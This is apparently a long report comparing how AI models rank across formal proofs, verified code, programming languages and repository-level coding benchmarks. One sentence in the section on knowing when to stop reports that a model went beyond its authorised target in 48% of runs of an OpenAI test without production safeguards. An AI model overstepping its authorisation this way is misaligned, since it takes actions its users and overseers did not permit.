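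MathArena has tested four current models on both final answers and formal proofs. On ArXivLean, a set of 53 theorems from recent papers, Opus 5.5 proved 25, Gemini 4 Argon 21, GPT-6.1 Sol 19 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 9. On the final-answer benchmark, Sol came first and Opus third, and the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.2. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus's strength in coding gives it an edge in Lean. This is plausible, but Opus's six-theorem lead over Sol could be chance, and results on AutoformBench partly contradict the explanation. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI rates better at maths than at software, solved 70 more tasks there than Claude Opus 5. Astra is about six weeks newer, so general improvement may account for part of its lead.

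### Formal proofs without a library

A simpler proof language can separate reasoning from knowledge of Lean. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduced ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in basic logic and equations. The rules of its main language fit in a short prompt. A proof might derive "B" from "A implies B" and "A", naming the rule at each step. The checker tolerates small notation errors, such as a missing bracket, and records the first real error.

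ProofGrid's proof tasks separated models that had similar scores on final-answer problems. On MATH 500, a set of final-answer problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5%, but on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks they scored 94% and 49% respectively. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly ahead of o3, but on a harder ProofGrid task it scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. Saturation on MATH 500 explains some of these differences, but o4-mini also ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models on most ProofGrid tasks, despite its strong contest scores.

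Models also wrote proofs containing steps they rejected when shown each one separately. Low scores on formal proofs can therefore reflect trouble sustaining a long argument, even when a model can judge each step correctly.

### Proofs that two programs do the same thing

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) compared five models' verdicts and proofs on 200 pairs of short programs in two small invented languages. One language uses unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations, and the other also inverts conditions, so that a loop repeats while its condition is false. One task required a verdict on whether the two programs were equivalent, with an explanation in ordinary language. Another required a formal proof for a checker.

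In one pair, both programs draw a row of the Mandelbrot set, but the first resets the variables *x* and *y* at the end of each pixel and the second at the start of the next. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both correctly answered that the programs are equivalent. In its explanation, Opus claimed that *x* and *y* are equal in the two programs at the start of each pass through the main loop. That is false between pixels, when only the first program has reset them. In one run, *x* and *y* at that point are 0 and 0 in the first program and 5 and 0 in the second.

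The table gives each model's results out of 200. The proof column counts proofs that the checker accepted without giving the model any feedback.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Accepted proofs | Malformed first responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 200 | 188 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 194 | 80 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 182 | 109 | 58 |
| GLM-5.3 | 173 | 106 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 157 | 81 | 44 |

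Overall, 90.6% of the verdicts were correct, but the checker accepted only 56.4% of the proofs. The same model ranks first on both measures, and the rank correlation between them is 0.4. It would be 0.7 if Luna and Qwen, which are one proof apart, swapped places. Verdicts are an especially weak test here because all 200 pairs are equivalent, so a program that always answered "equivalent" would have got every one right.

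The proof scores also partly reflect whether models format their output correctly. Opus 5.5 produced malformed output on 58 tasks, compared with one for Sol. When Wang and colleagues let the models revise their proofs using the checker's feedback, Opus rose from 54.5% to 97.5%, closing nearly all of its gap to Sol. GLM-5.3 rose from 53% to 79.5%, and Luna from 40.5% to 73.5%. A buyer whose tools return error messages to the model would therefore see a different ranking from one who uses the model's first reply.

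Accepted proofs differ in how much the model proved itself, because it could leave steps as assumptions for an automatic solver to check. On the 146 tasks where both Sol and Luna had an accepted proof, these assumptions covered 6.6% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.6% in Luna's. The solver checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so acceptance here is a weaker guarantee than acceptance by Lean's kernel.

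### Verified code in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Verified code comes with a machine-checked proof that it does what its specification says. Dafny, a language for this purpose, needs much less proof text than Lean. This program adds up the first *n* odd numbers:

```
method OddSum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * n
{
  s := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && s == i * i
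  {
    s := s + 2 * i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and the `invariant` line states what is true every time the loop begins. The invariant contains the same idea as the Lean proof. In Lean the model has to write out the proof itself, but here an automatic solver does the algebra and the rest of the reasoning. Verus works similarly for Rust programs, where the model must also handle details such as numbers too large for the format that stores them.

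Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, wrote matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three systems. The table gives the percentage each model solved, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9 (1) | 11.7 (2) | 11.7 (1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3 (2) | 24.7 (1) | 7.8 (2) |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.5 (3) | 6.5 (6=) | 5.2 (4) |
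| Qwen3-235B | 18.3 (4) | 9.1 (3) | 3.8 (5) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 17.3 (5) | 6.5 (6=) | 3.5 (6) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.5 (6) | 7.0 (5) | 7.0 (3) |
| Devstral 2 | 6.1 (7) | 7.3 (4) | 3.4 (7) |

The rank correlation is 0.79 between Dafny and Lean, 0.50 between Dafny and Verus, and 0.54 between Verus and Lean. The lower two figures probably overstate the disagreement, since five of the seven Verus scores are within about two tasks of one another. Gemini's lead over Codex in Verus is larger, at 19 tasks to 9, but Gemini had 15 rounds of repair and Codex had 8. The open model GPT-OSS also gained a lot from extra attempts. With ten passes instead of one, it solved 14.3% of the Lean tasks, more than Codex did in its single pass.

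Even when proofs are machine-checked, scores can depend on a model acting as grader. Merge sort and bubble sort can both satisfy the same sorting specification, so Zhao and colleagues used a language model to reject programs that passed the verifier but didn't implement the requested algorithm. In Lean, 18 of Codex's programs passed the verifier, and the judge accepted 9 of them. The judge's filter also reversed the order of GPT-OSS and Gemini in Lean, putting Gemini ahead.

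An earlier study, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), also found that the best model varied by language, with Claude Opus 4.1 leading in Dafny and GPT-5 in Verus and Lean. The success rates were 82.2% for Dafny, 44.2% for Verus and 26.8% for Lean. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that the study's problems differ between languages, so the change of leader may be due to the problems. The study attributes Lean's low rate mainly to training data, in which Lean is used mostly for mathematics and much less for verifying code. If that is right, a model that leads in formal mathematics may not lead in verified software, even within Lean.

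Benchmarks of verified code also differ in how much the model has to write. *P$^{3}$* (2026) classifies DafnyBench as requiring only the proof annotations, the vericoding benchmark and AlgoVeri as requiring code and proof, and the Lean benchmark Verina as requiring the specification as well. DafnyBench is the easiest of these and is close to saturation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model solves about 89% of its tasks and all the tested models together solve about 96%, so the other models solved roughly two thirds of the tasks that the best one missed. On AutoformBench, adding the other eight models' results to Astra's gains only one task out of 341. Trying a second model could therefore help someone verifying Dafny code, but would add little to the best model on hard Lean theorems.

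A better harness can also raise scores. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a system that repeatedly repairs its code and annotations using the verifier's messages. It solved 92.7% of DafnyBench, compared with 89% for the best single model and 96% for all the models together. On a new set of 250 competition-style programming problems in Dafny, it did much better than GPT-5.5 alone. They also found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary runtime tests measure different aspects of the code, so a ranking on verified code can't replace one based on running tests.

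## The same problems in different programming languages

The AlgoVeri tests used the same algorithms in different verification languages, and the model rankings agreed only moderately across languages. Ordinary programming languages allow a cleaner version of this experiment, because running a program on test inputs shows whether it works, without a grader or a proof. If coding were a single skill, the model that solves the most problems in Python would also solve the most in Rust.

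### How Multi-LCB changes only the language

LiveCodeBench is a popular set of problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It records when each problem appeared, so evaluators can restrict a test to problems newer than a model's training data. It tests models only in Python, but *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 12 languages.

AtCoder and Codeforces problems require a program that reads its input as text and prints an answer, which works in any language. LeetCode problems require a Python function, and Python code checks what the function returns. A LeetCode version of the odd-number problem might check that `odd_sum(3)` returns 9. In the converted version, the program reads the line "3" and has to print "9". A list such as `[3, 2, 2]` becomes the line "3 2 2", and a grid starts with a line giving the number of rows. The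 same pairs of inputs and outputs can then test a solution in any of the 12 languages. Ivanova and colleagues read about 500 tasks by hand and found none that depended on a quirk of one language.

Each model got the English problem statement and a prompt naming the language, and wrote one program without seeing any compiler messages. The program had to pass every test, with a limit of six seconds per test in every language. If this limit hurts any language, it is probably Python, because Python programs run slowly.

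Ivanova and colleagues tested 22 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They ran two of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, at both low and medium reasoning settings, which makes 24 rows of results. Each score is an average over ten runs.

The main results use problems from February to May 2025. Models did better on older problems, and their scores dropped suddenly around their training cutoffs, so they had probably seen some of the older problems. The paper gives August 2025 as the approximate cutoff for GPT-OSS, which is later than these problems. But OpenAI released the GPT-OSS models that month, so their training data probably end earlier.

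### A lead in Python that disappears in Rust

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking beats GPT-OSS-120B in Python, 74.0% to 71.1%, but loses to it in Rust, 47.7% to 70.5%. The table gives the six rows with the highest averages over all 12 languages, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 (1) | 73.9 (1) | 47.7 (6) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 71.1 (2) | 70.4 (2) | 70.5 (1) |
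| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 66.3 (3) | 67.8 (3) | 63.1 (2) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 64.0 (4) | 62.4 (5) | 51.7 (5) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 63.6 (5) | 62.7 (4) | 61.9 (3) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 56.0 (6) | 56.8 (6) | 56.0 (4) |

Between Python and Java, only Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} = 0.94$$

Between Python and Rust, the squared differences are 25, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 36:

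$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 36}{6 \times 35} = -0.03$$

So among these six, the Python ranking predicts the Java ranking almost perfectly and gives no information about the Rust ranking.

The Rust figure of -0.03 depends heavily on one model, though. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's fall from first to last contributes 25 of the 36 in the sum of squared rank differences, and ρ among the other five rows is 0.7. The choice of six rows also matters, since GPT-OSS-120B appears twice. If the next model down, an earlier version of Qwen3-235B, replaces its low-setting row, ρ rises to 0.37. The two orders agree poorly with either set of six rows, but the exact value of ρ deserves little weight.

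Rust is also the most extreme of the 11 other languages. The next table compares the two leading models in each language and gives ρ between its ranking of the same six rows and the Python ranking.

| Language | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | GPT-OSS-120B, medium | ρ with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 75.8 | 72.3 | 0.99 |
| Java | 73.9 | 70.4 | 0.94 |
| C# | 66.5 | 57.3 | 0.94 |
| PHP | 69.0 | 66.1 | 0.94 |
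| Scala | 57.6 | 54.1 | 0.83 |
| JavaScript | 67.0 | 70.5 | 0.77 |
| Kotlin | 67.7 | 71.0 | 0.77 |
| TypeScript | 62.5 | 70.3 | 0.66 |
| Go | 56.7 | 69.9 | 0.43 |
| Ruby | 49.4 | 70.2 | 0.14 |
| Rust | 47.7 | 70.5 | -0.03 |

The median ρ is 0.77, which is decent agreement. But someone who chose between these two models by their Python scores would pick the weaker one for six of the 11 languages. That model scores about 3 points lower in Kotlin and JavaScript, and more than 20 points lower in Ruby and Rust. In Scala, DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than both, at 62.3%.

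Rust's strict compiler may explain part of Qwen's drop, but it can't explain all of it, because Qwen loses almost as much in Ruby, which is about as forgiving as Python.

Some of the gaps in Multi-LCB probably have little to do with programming ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older Alibaba model, scores 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with type annotations, so a model that can solve a problem in one should be able to solve it in the other. The gap more likely comes from something like how the model's JavaScript programs read their input. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fail a task because of its input and output format. Such failures matter less to buyers, whose programs rarely read contest-style input.

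### The correlation over the whole table

Over all 24 rows, the squared rank differences between Python and Rust add up to 871.5 (the half comes from a tie), and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 871.5}{24 \times 575} = 0.62$$

The correlation rises from -0.03 to 0.62 mostly because the full table covers a wider range of Python scores, from 17% to 74%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking ranks last in Rust among the six models but sixth among all 24.

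The correlation between Python and Java moves slightly the other way, from 0.94 to 0.89. The full table includes two Nvidia models, neither in the top six, that are strong in Python and much weaker in the other languages. One of them, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, scores 64.4% in Python, which puts it fourth of 24, just ahead of Qwen3-30B-Thinking. It scores 44.2% in C++, 40.8% in Java, 10.8% in JavaScript and 2.8% in Rust. The other, OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron, falls from 56.0% in Python to 1.1% in Rust. Without these two models, ρ is 0.96 between Python and Java and 0.85 between Python and Rust.

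ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B has a quarter as many parameters as OpenReasoning-Nemotron. It scores 22.1% in Python, 42 points behind Nemotron, but 21.8% in Rust, 19 points ahead. A Python leaderboard would therefore badly mislead someone choosing between them for work in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues attribute Nemotron's sharp drop to training that did not explicitly cover languages other than Python.

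In the full table, most models keep roughly the same place across languages, and the ones that don't are either close rivals or very narrow specialists. A buyer can often spot the specialists in advance, because their developers usually describe what they trained them on. But a buyer would have no obvious reason to expect Qwen3-235B-Thinking to have trouble in Ruby, since it does very well in Python, C++ and Java.

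### How much of this is noise

Chance could explain part of Qwen's lead over GPT-OSS-120B in Python, but it can't explain the gap between them in Rust. Over the ten runs, Qwen's Python score varied by about 3.7 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by about 2.1. If these are standard deviations, the difference between one run of each model has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. GPT-OSS would then beat Qwen in about one pair of runs in four, even though Qwen is 2.9 points better on average. In Rust, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points, much smaller than the gap of 22.8 points.

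Ivanova and colleagues also repeated the test at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, and the ranking still reversed between Python and Rust. At the highest temperature, Qwen led by 73.7% to 69.1% in Python and trailed by 54.2% to 70.5% in Rust. These repeats all use the same problems, so they don't show how much the scores would change with a new set.

Ivanova and colleagues also compared their Python scores with those published by the models' developers or on LiveCodeBench's own leaderboard. In the eight comparisons that use the problems from February to May 2025, the scores differ by about 3 points on average, and ρ between the two rankings is 0.90. These rankings differ only in who ran the test, and they agree about as well as the Python and Java rankings do. The small differences between the Python ranking and those for Java, C++, C# and PHP are therefore probably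 mostly noise.

### Where the order holds

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) also gave models the same 1,651 contest problems in five languages, with five attempts per problem, and found almost no change in the ranking between languages. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of Rust programs that did not compile.

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | C | Rust | Rust, not compiling |
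|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 68 | 69 | 65 | 67 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 | 57 | 59 | 56 | 55 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44 | 42 | 43 | 39 | 34 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 37 | 31 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 35 | 35 | 30 | 24 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36 | 34 | 36 | 31 | 25 | 31 |

The top four models rank in the same order in all five languages. The bottom two swap places in Java, C and Rust, each time by one point. No pair of languages has a ρ below 0.94.

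The models in PROBE are much further apart than the leaders in Multi-LCB. GPT-4.1 mini leads Gemini by 13 points in Python, and none of the six models loses more than 14 points between Python and Rust. None of them performs well only in Python, as Nemotron does. PROBE is therefore good evidence that a large lead carries over between languages, but it provides little evidence about small leads. The models are also old, and only two are proprietary.

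Unfamiliar languages mainly hurt weaker models. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini score 2 or 3 points lower in Rust than in Python, while the four smaller models score 10 to 14 points lower, largely because many of their programs don't compile. Nogueira and colleagues then gave the models their failed programs and the error messages, and allowed up to two rounds of repair. The share of programs that passed rose by 7 points in Rust and 4 in Python. Multi-LCB allows no repairs, so it probably exaggerates the difference between languages for someone whose tools show the model its compiler errors.

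### A stable top and an unstable third place

Newer models, including proprietary ones, show a similar pattern when they insert logging statements, a task closer to everyday programming. Logging statements are lines of code that record what a program is doing, so that developers can later find out why it failed. For *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues removed logging statements from functions in 60 public codebases, ten in each of six languages, and asked seven models to put them back.

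This comparison is less controlled than Multi-LCB or PROBE, because the Java problems come from different projects than the Python ones. A change in the ranking could therefore come from the projects rather than the language, and agreement between the rankings is more impressive than it would be with identical problems.

The score depends mostly on putting the statement in the right place:

$$\text{score} = P \times (0.5 + 0.25F + 0.25Q)$$

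*P* is the share of logging statements in the right place. Among those, *F* is the share that call the right logging tool, and *Q* is the average quality of the severity level, the message and the recorded variables. On Java, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has *P* = 0.82, *F* = 0.96 and *Q* = 0.84, for a score of 0.78. A model that always chose the wrong place would score zero, even if its messages were good.

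Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all six languages, and the average ρ between pairs of languages was 0.912. Third place went to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in Java and Go, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Python and JavaScript, and GLM-5 in C++ and C#. Zhong and colleagues tried 512 other ways of weighting the score, and none of them changed the top two in any language.

The margins explain most of this. Gemini led Claude by 11 to 19 points (out of 100) in every language. Third and fourth place were never more than 3.4 points apart, and in JavaScript GPT-5.4 and Kimi had the same score to three decimal places. Someone who can afford the best model could identify it for all six languages by testing in any one of them, but someone choosing between Kimi, GLM and GPT-5.4 would need results in the programming language they use.

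Zhong and colleagues then ran a more realistic test, in which the model rankings agreed much less across languages. They found 744 cases in which a developer had added a logging statement to existing code, gave the models the code from before the change, and asked them to write the new statement. The average ρ between languages fell to 0.195, with a 95% interval from -0.026 to 0.400. Gemini was first in Python, Go and C# but last in C++, while GLM-5 was first in C++ and last in Go.

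Small samples probably cause a good part of that fall. Python has 426 of the 744 cases, C# has 34 and C++ has 23. If a model puts 40% of statements in the right place, its score on 23 cases has a standard error of about 10 points. In the larger C++ test, the models from second to last place were all within 9 points of one another, so an order based on 23 cases is mostly chance. Random reordering pulls ρ towards zero even if the true order never changes, and the interval doesn't correct for this. Still, the test with realistic changes is closer to what a developer would want from a model, so the true agreement on this kind of work is probably below 0.912 but above the figure from that test.

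### Users' votes by language

In *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), users asked for a program, ran the versions written by two anonymous models, and voted for the better one. Among ten models available in February 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini led overall and did best in Python, Java and C++, but Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest win rate in Rust.

The Rust result is weak evidence of a reversal. Python accounts for more than 4,000 of the roughly 14,000 conversations, while Rust has so few that Zhuo and colleagues group it with Go and C under "Others" in their chart of languages. A model needed only three conversations in a language to appear in the breakdown. Users also asked for different things in different languages, so Gemini may have had easier requests in Rust.

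The overall ranking had a ρ of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a Python-only test, and 0.68 with the coding votes on a general chatbot-comparison site. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the weak agreement with BigCodeBench to its restriction to Python. That may be part of the reason, but the higher correlation with another set of votes suggests that the method of judging matters too. BigCodeBench scores programs by automated tests, while users voting on a website they asked a model to build also care about how it looks.

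### Stronger agents in a rarer language

Agents with stronger models lose very little accuracy when the programming language changes, but they usually do more work. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) had five models attempt 100 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. OCaml is the rarest of the four languages. A large public collection of code has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml.

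The models ran in a simple harness, mini-swe-agent, with up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. Unlike in Multi-LCB, they could run all the tests and keep repairing their programs. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model had a working program at some point in the run, followed by its output tokens relative to Python on the same problem.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml | Tokens, Java | Tokens, Rust | Tokens, OCaml |
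|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 1.30× | 1.36× | 1.30× |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 1.34× | 1.57× | 1.54× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 1.18× | 1.16× | 1.28× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84 | 79 | 84 | 77 | 1.21× | 1.20× | 1.69× |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 82 | 86 | 62 | 0.85× | 1.07× | 1.44× |

The three stronger models stay ahead of the two weaker ones in every language. The order within each group changes a little, but the top three score so close to the maximum that 100 problems are too few to distinguish them. The only large drop is for Google's Gemma, which ties with Qwen in Python but falls 15 points behind it in OCaml. Gemma's problem was mostly OCaml's syntax, since 92% of its failed OCaml versions did not compile. On one problem, it failed through 14 rewrites, several of them identical to earlier ones, then identified the error and passed with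 the same algorithm.

The "working program at some point" measure gives credit even when a model doesn't stop and submit its program. GLM-5.2 wrote a working program for all 100 Python problems but ran out of time on 26 of them before submitting. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 7. DeepSeek V4 lost most of its score on ProofBench because of the same weakness, though on the Python problems the user would still have the working file.

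The stronger models may cope with OCaml partly because they do some of the work in Python. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones, sometimes for a quick calculation and sometimes to write a full solution and translate it. On one OCaml problem, Claude Sonnet spent 23 turns exploring in Python, and its first OCaml program then passed all 42 tests. Wu and colleagues cite Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, who describe agents developing in Python first when the target language is unfamiliar. This lets an agent use its Python ability in other languages, at least for short programs. In Multi-LCB, by contrast, a model has to write the final program in one go.

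### What each language costs

The token ratios in the table compare runs on the same problem, because some problems take far more work than others in any language. Wu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline token count and estimates how much each language multiplies it. All five language models use significantly more tokens in OCaml than in Python (28% to 69% more). All except Gemma also use significantly more in Java and Rust than in Python.

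For the three open-weight models, the median OCaml run uses 6,706 tokens in total, compared with 2,548 in Python. The extra tokens go mainly to repairs, especially for Gemma and Qwen, rather than to longer programs. The median finished OCaml program is 272 tokens long, about the same as in Java (276) and shorter than in Rust (303).

Claude Sonnet uses the fewest tokens on a typical problem in Python, but its total tokens per solved problem are highest there, at 6,099, compared with 4,534 in Rust. A few very long runs account for much of the Python total, so with only 100 problems the difference could easily be chance.

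Whether GPT-5.5 uses fewer tokens than GLM-5.2 depends on the language. Both use about 2,000 tokens per solved problem in Python, but in OCaml GPT-5.5 uses 2,181 and GLM uses 3,251. Wu and colleagues estimate that 400 runs, 100 in each language, cost about $25 with GLM, $100 with GPT-5.5 and $150 with Claude Sonnet at July 2026 prices. GLM's lower price outweighs its extra token use in OCaml, so someone with many short, easily tested programs to write would have good reason to choose it in any of the four languages.

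## Abstract reasoning tests compared with work on software repositories

The prompt for a contest problem or a reasoning puzzle contains everything the model needs. In a repository-level task, the model has to find the relevant code, change it without breaking anything else, and decide when it has finished. Among current models, one that is much stronger overall is usually better at this kind of work too. But two models can tie on general benchmarks while one completes about twice as much repository work as the other.

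### From an issue to passing tests

Suppose a large codebase contains this function:

```
def is_square(n):
    r = math.sqrt(n)
    return r == int(r)
```

A user files an issue (a bug report) because `is_square(10**16 + 1)` returns true, although 10¹⁶ + 1 is not a perfect square. Python's `math.sqrt` rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶ before taking the root, so the result is exactly 10⁸. On a reasoning test, the question would be why the function fails and how to fix it. A strong model would answer that the function should use `math.isqrt` to compute the whole-number part of the root exactly, then check whether its square equals the original number.

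An agent gets only the issue and the codebase. It searches for `is_square`, runs the function to reproduce the bug, makes the edit and runs the existing tests. One test now fails because it calls `is_square(9.0)`, and `math.isqrt` doesn't accept numbers with a decimal point. The agent has to read the error, handle that case and run the tests again. Suppose the command-line tool also has its own copy of the old function. An agent that fixes only one copy before submitting has understood the bug, but it fails the task if a hidden test covers the other copy.

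Finding all the right code is probably the hardest of these steps in large codebases. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks from 29 large software systems, such as the Python interpreter and Kubernetes. Each task starts from a proposal of about 5,000 words, which describes a new feature and its design but gives little information about which code to change. The average codebase has 2.4 million lines, and the developers' solutions changed about 5,500. While working on a first solution, the agents spent 60% of their turns looking for the relevant code. Even so, they edited only 37% to 65% of the existing files that the developers had changed, and the best agents solved 14 tasks.

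Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of the files and interfaces in the developers' solution. Claude Opus 5 went from 14 solved tasks to 34, GPT-5.6 Sol from 3 to 25, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 1 to 17. Opus solved nearly five times as many tasks as Sol without the list, but only 1.4 times as many with it. Much of Opus's advantage may therefore come from working out what to change, although the first ratio is very uncertain because Sol solved only 3 tasks without the list.

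Agents need to be able to run tools, but this ability rarely decides whether they succeed. Peng and colleagues divided each failed task among several causes. Out of 100 tasks, tool errors accounted for at most 1.5 failures per agent, while poor recovery from errors accounted for 5 to 19. Agents typically repeated a repair that didn't work, or made a repair and never checked it.

Knowing when to stop is a separate skill. In the OpenCode harness, Sol failed 49 of the 100 tasks without leaving a run that could be analysed, mainly because it ran out of time before submitting. An agent can also stop too early, or keep going when it should give up. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

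Lack of technical knowledge, which matters a lot on tests like GPQA, seems to cause few failures in software work. In *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 sorted 600 failed runs from each of three models by cause. In its classification, gaps in technical knowledge caused 5% to 8% of the failures, misunderstood requirements 30% to 34%, and incomplete or harmful fixes 29% to 42%. Sonnet was one of the three models, so some of the failures it classified were its own. Misunderstanding a requirement is also arguably a failure of reasoning, so these figures don't show that reasoning is unimportant in software work.

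### Where current models stand

The best-known reasoning tests no longer separate the leading models. GPQA Diamond is saturated, and OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The software company MindStudio points out that Astra ran with an adapter that carries the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart ran without it. The chart therefore can't show how far Astra is ahead. SWE-Bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, is nearly saturated too.

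The top scores on Terminal-Bench 4 still leave room for improvement, and Epoch AI's general index is a reasonable proxy for reasoning ability. The index includes ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond, but also software benchmarks, so its rankings are closer to software rankings than those of a pure reasoning test would be. The table combines index values from Lee with Terminal-Bench scores from MindStudio.

| Model | General index | Terminal-Bench 4 (%) |
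|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 57.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 37.3 |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, so ρ is 1, but the orders of three models would match by chance one time in six. Astra's 2.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench would be one or two of the 63 tasks that Li and colleagues ran. If Astra and Fable swapped places, as they do on Epoch AI's software index, ρ would fall to 0.5. Differences in settings could move the scores by much more than 2.1 points, as the change of harness did for Claude Opus 5 in Li and colleagues' tests.

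Sol's position is more informative. It is only two points behind Fable on the general index but 18.5 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

LoLBench allows a better comparison because Peng and colleagues ran four models in the same three harnesses, and all four have an Epoch AI index value. The table shows the percentage of each proposal's sections that the agents completed. A section counts as completed when all its new tests pass. This measure separates the models better than the number of fully solved tasks, which are rare.

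| Model | General index | OpenCode | PI | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 16.2 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The rank correlation with the index is 0.8 in PI and mini-SWE-agent, and 0.95 in OpenCode, where Sol and Kimi tie. These values depend on a few near-ties. If Sol and Kimi swapped places on LoLBench, the correlation of 0.8 would rise to 1. If Opus and Sol, which are half a point apart, swapped places on the index, that correlation would fall to 0.4.

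The gap between Opus and Sol is much more solid. They are tied on the index, but Opus completes two to three times as many sections in every harness. The harness doesn't explain the gap, since Opus completes 26.3% of the sections in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Sol completes 13.6% in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Opus also solves 14 whole tasks to Sol's 3, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Buyers therefore have a very good reason to prefer Opus for work like this, even though the general index doesn't favor either model.

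### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Most of this isn't repository work, but it needs some of the same skills, because a model has to gather context and use tools before it can produce anything. In the first round, in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate what a model can do in a job. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier AI instead of with people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them.

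A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the successors of both. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the general index, but in hand grading GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

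A grid puzzle would be unlikely to expose the weaknesses that Hong describes. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. This preference also matters in software, because a model that overrates its own work will tend to submit it too early.

Hand grading limits how many tasks a test like this can include, so a few tasks could account for a good part of the 17 points. On GDPx, another test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra came out slightly ahead of Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues chose fields for GDPx where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as quantitative trading and materials science, while Epoch AI's tasks come from one small research organisation. A buyer whose work resembles neither set should probably treat the two models as close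 overall and test both.

### Weak and negative correlations in APTBench

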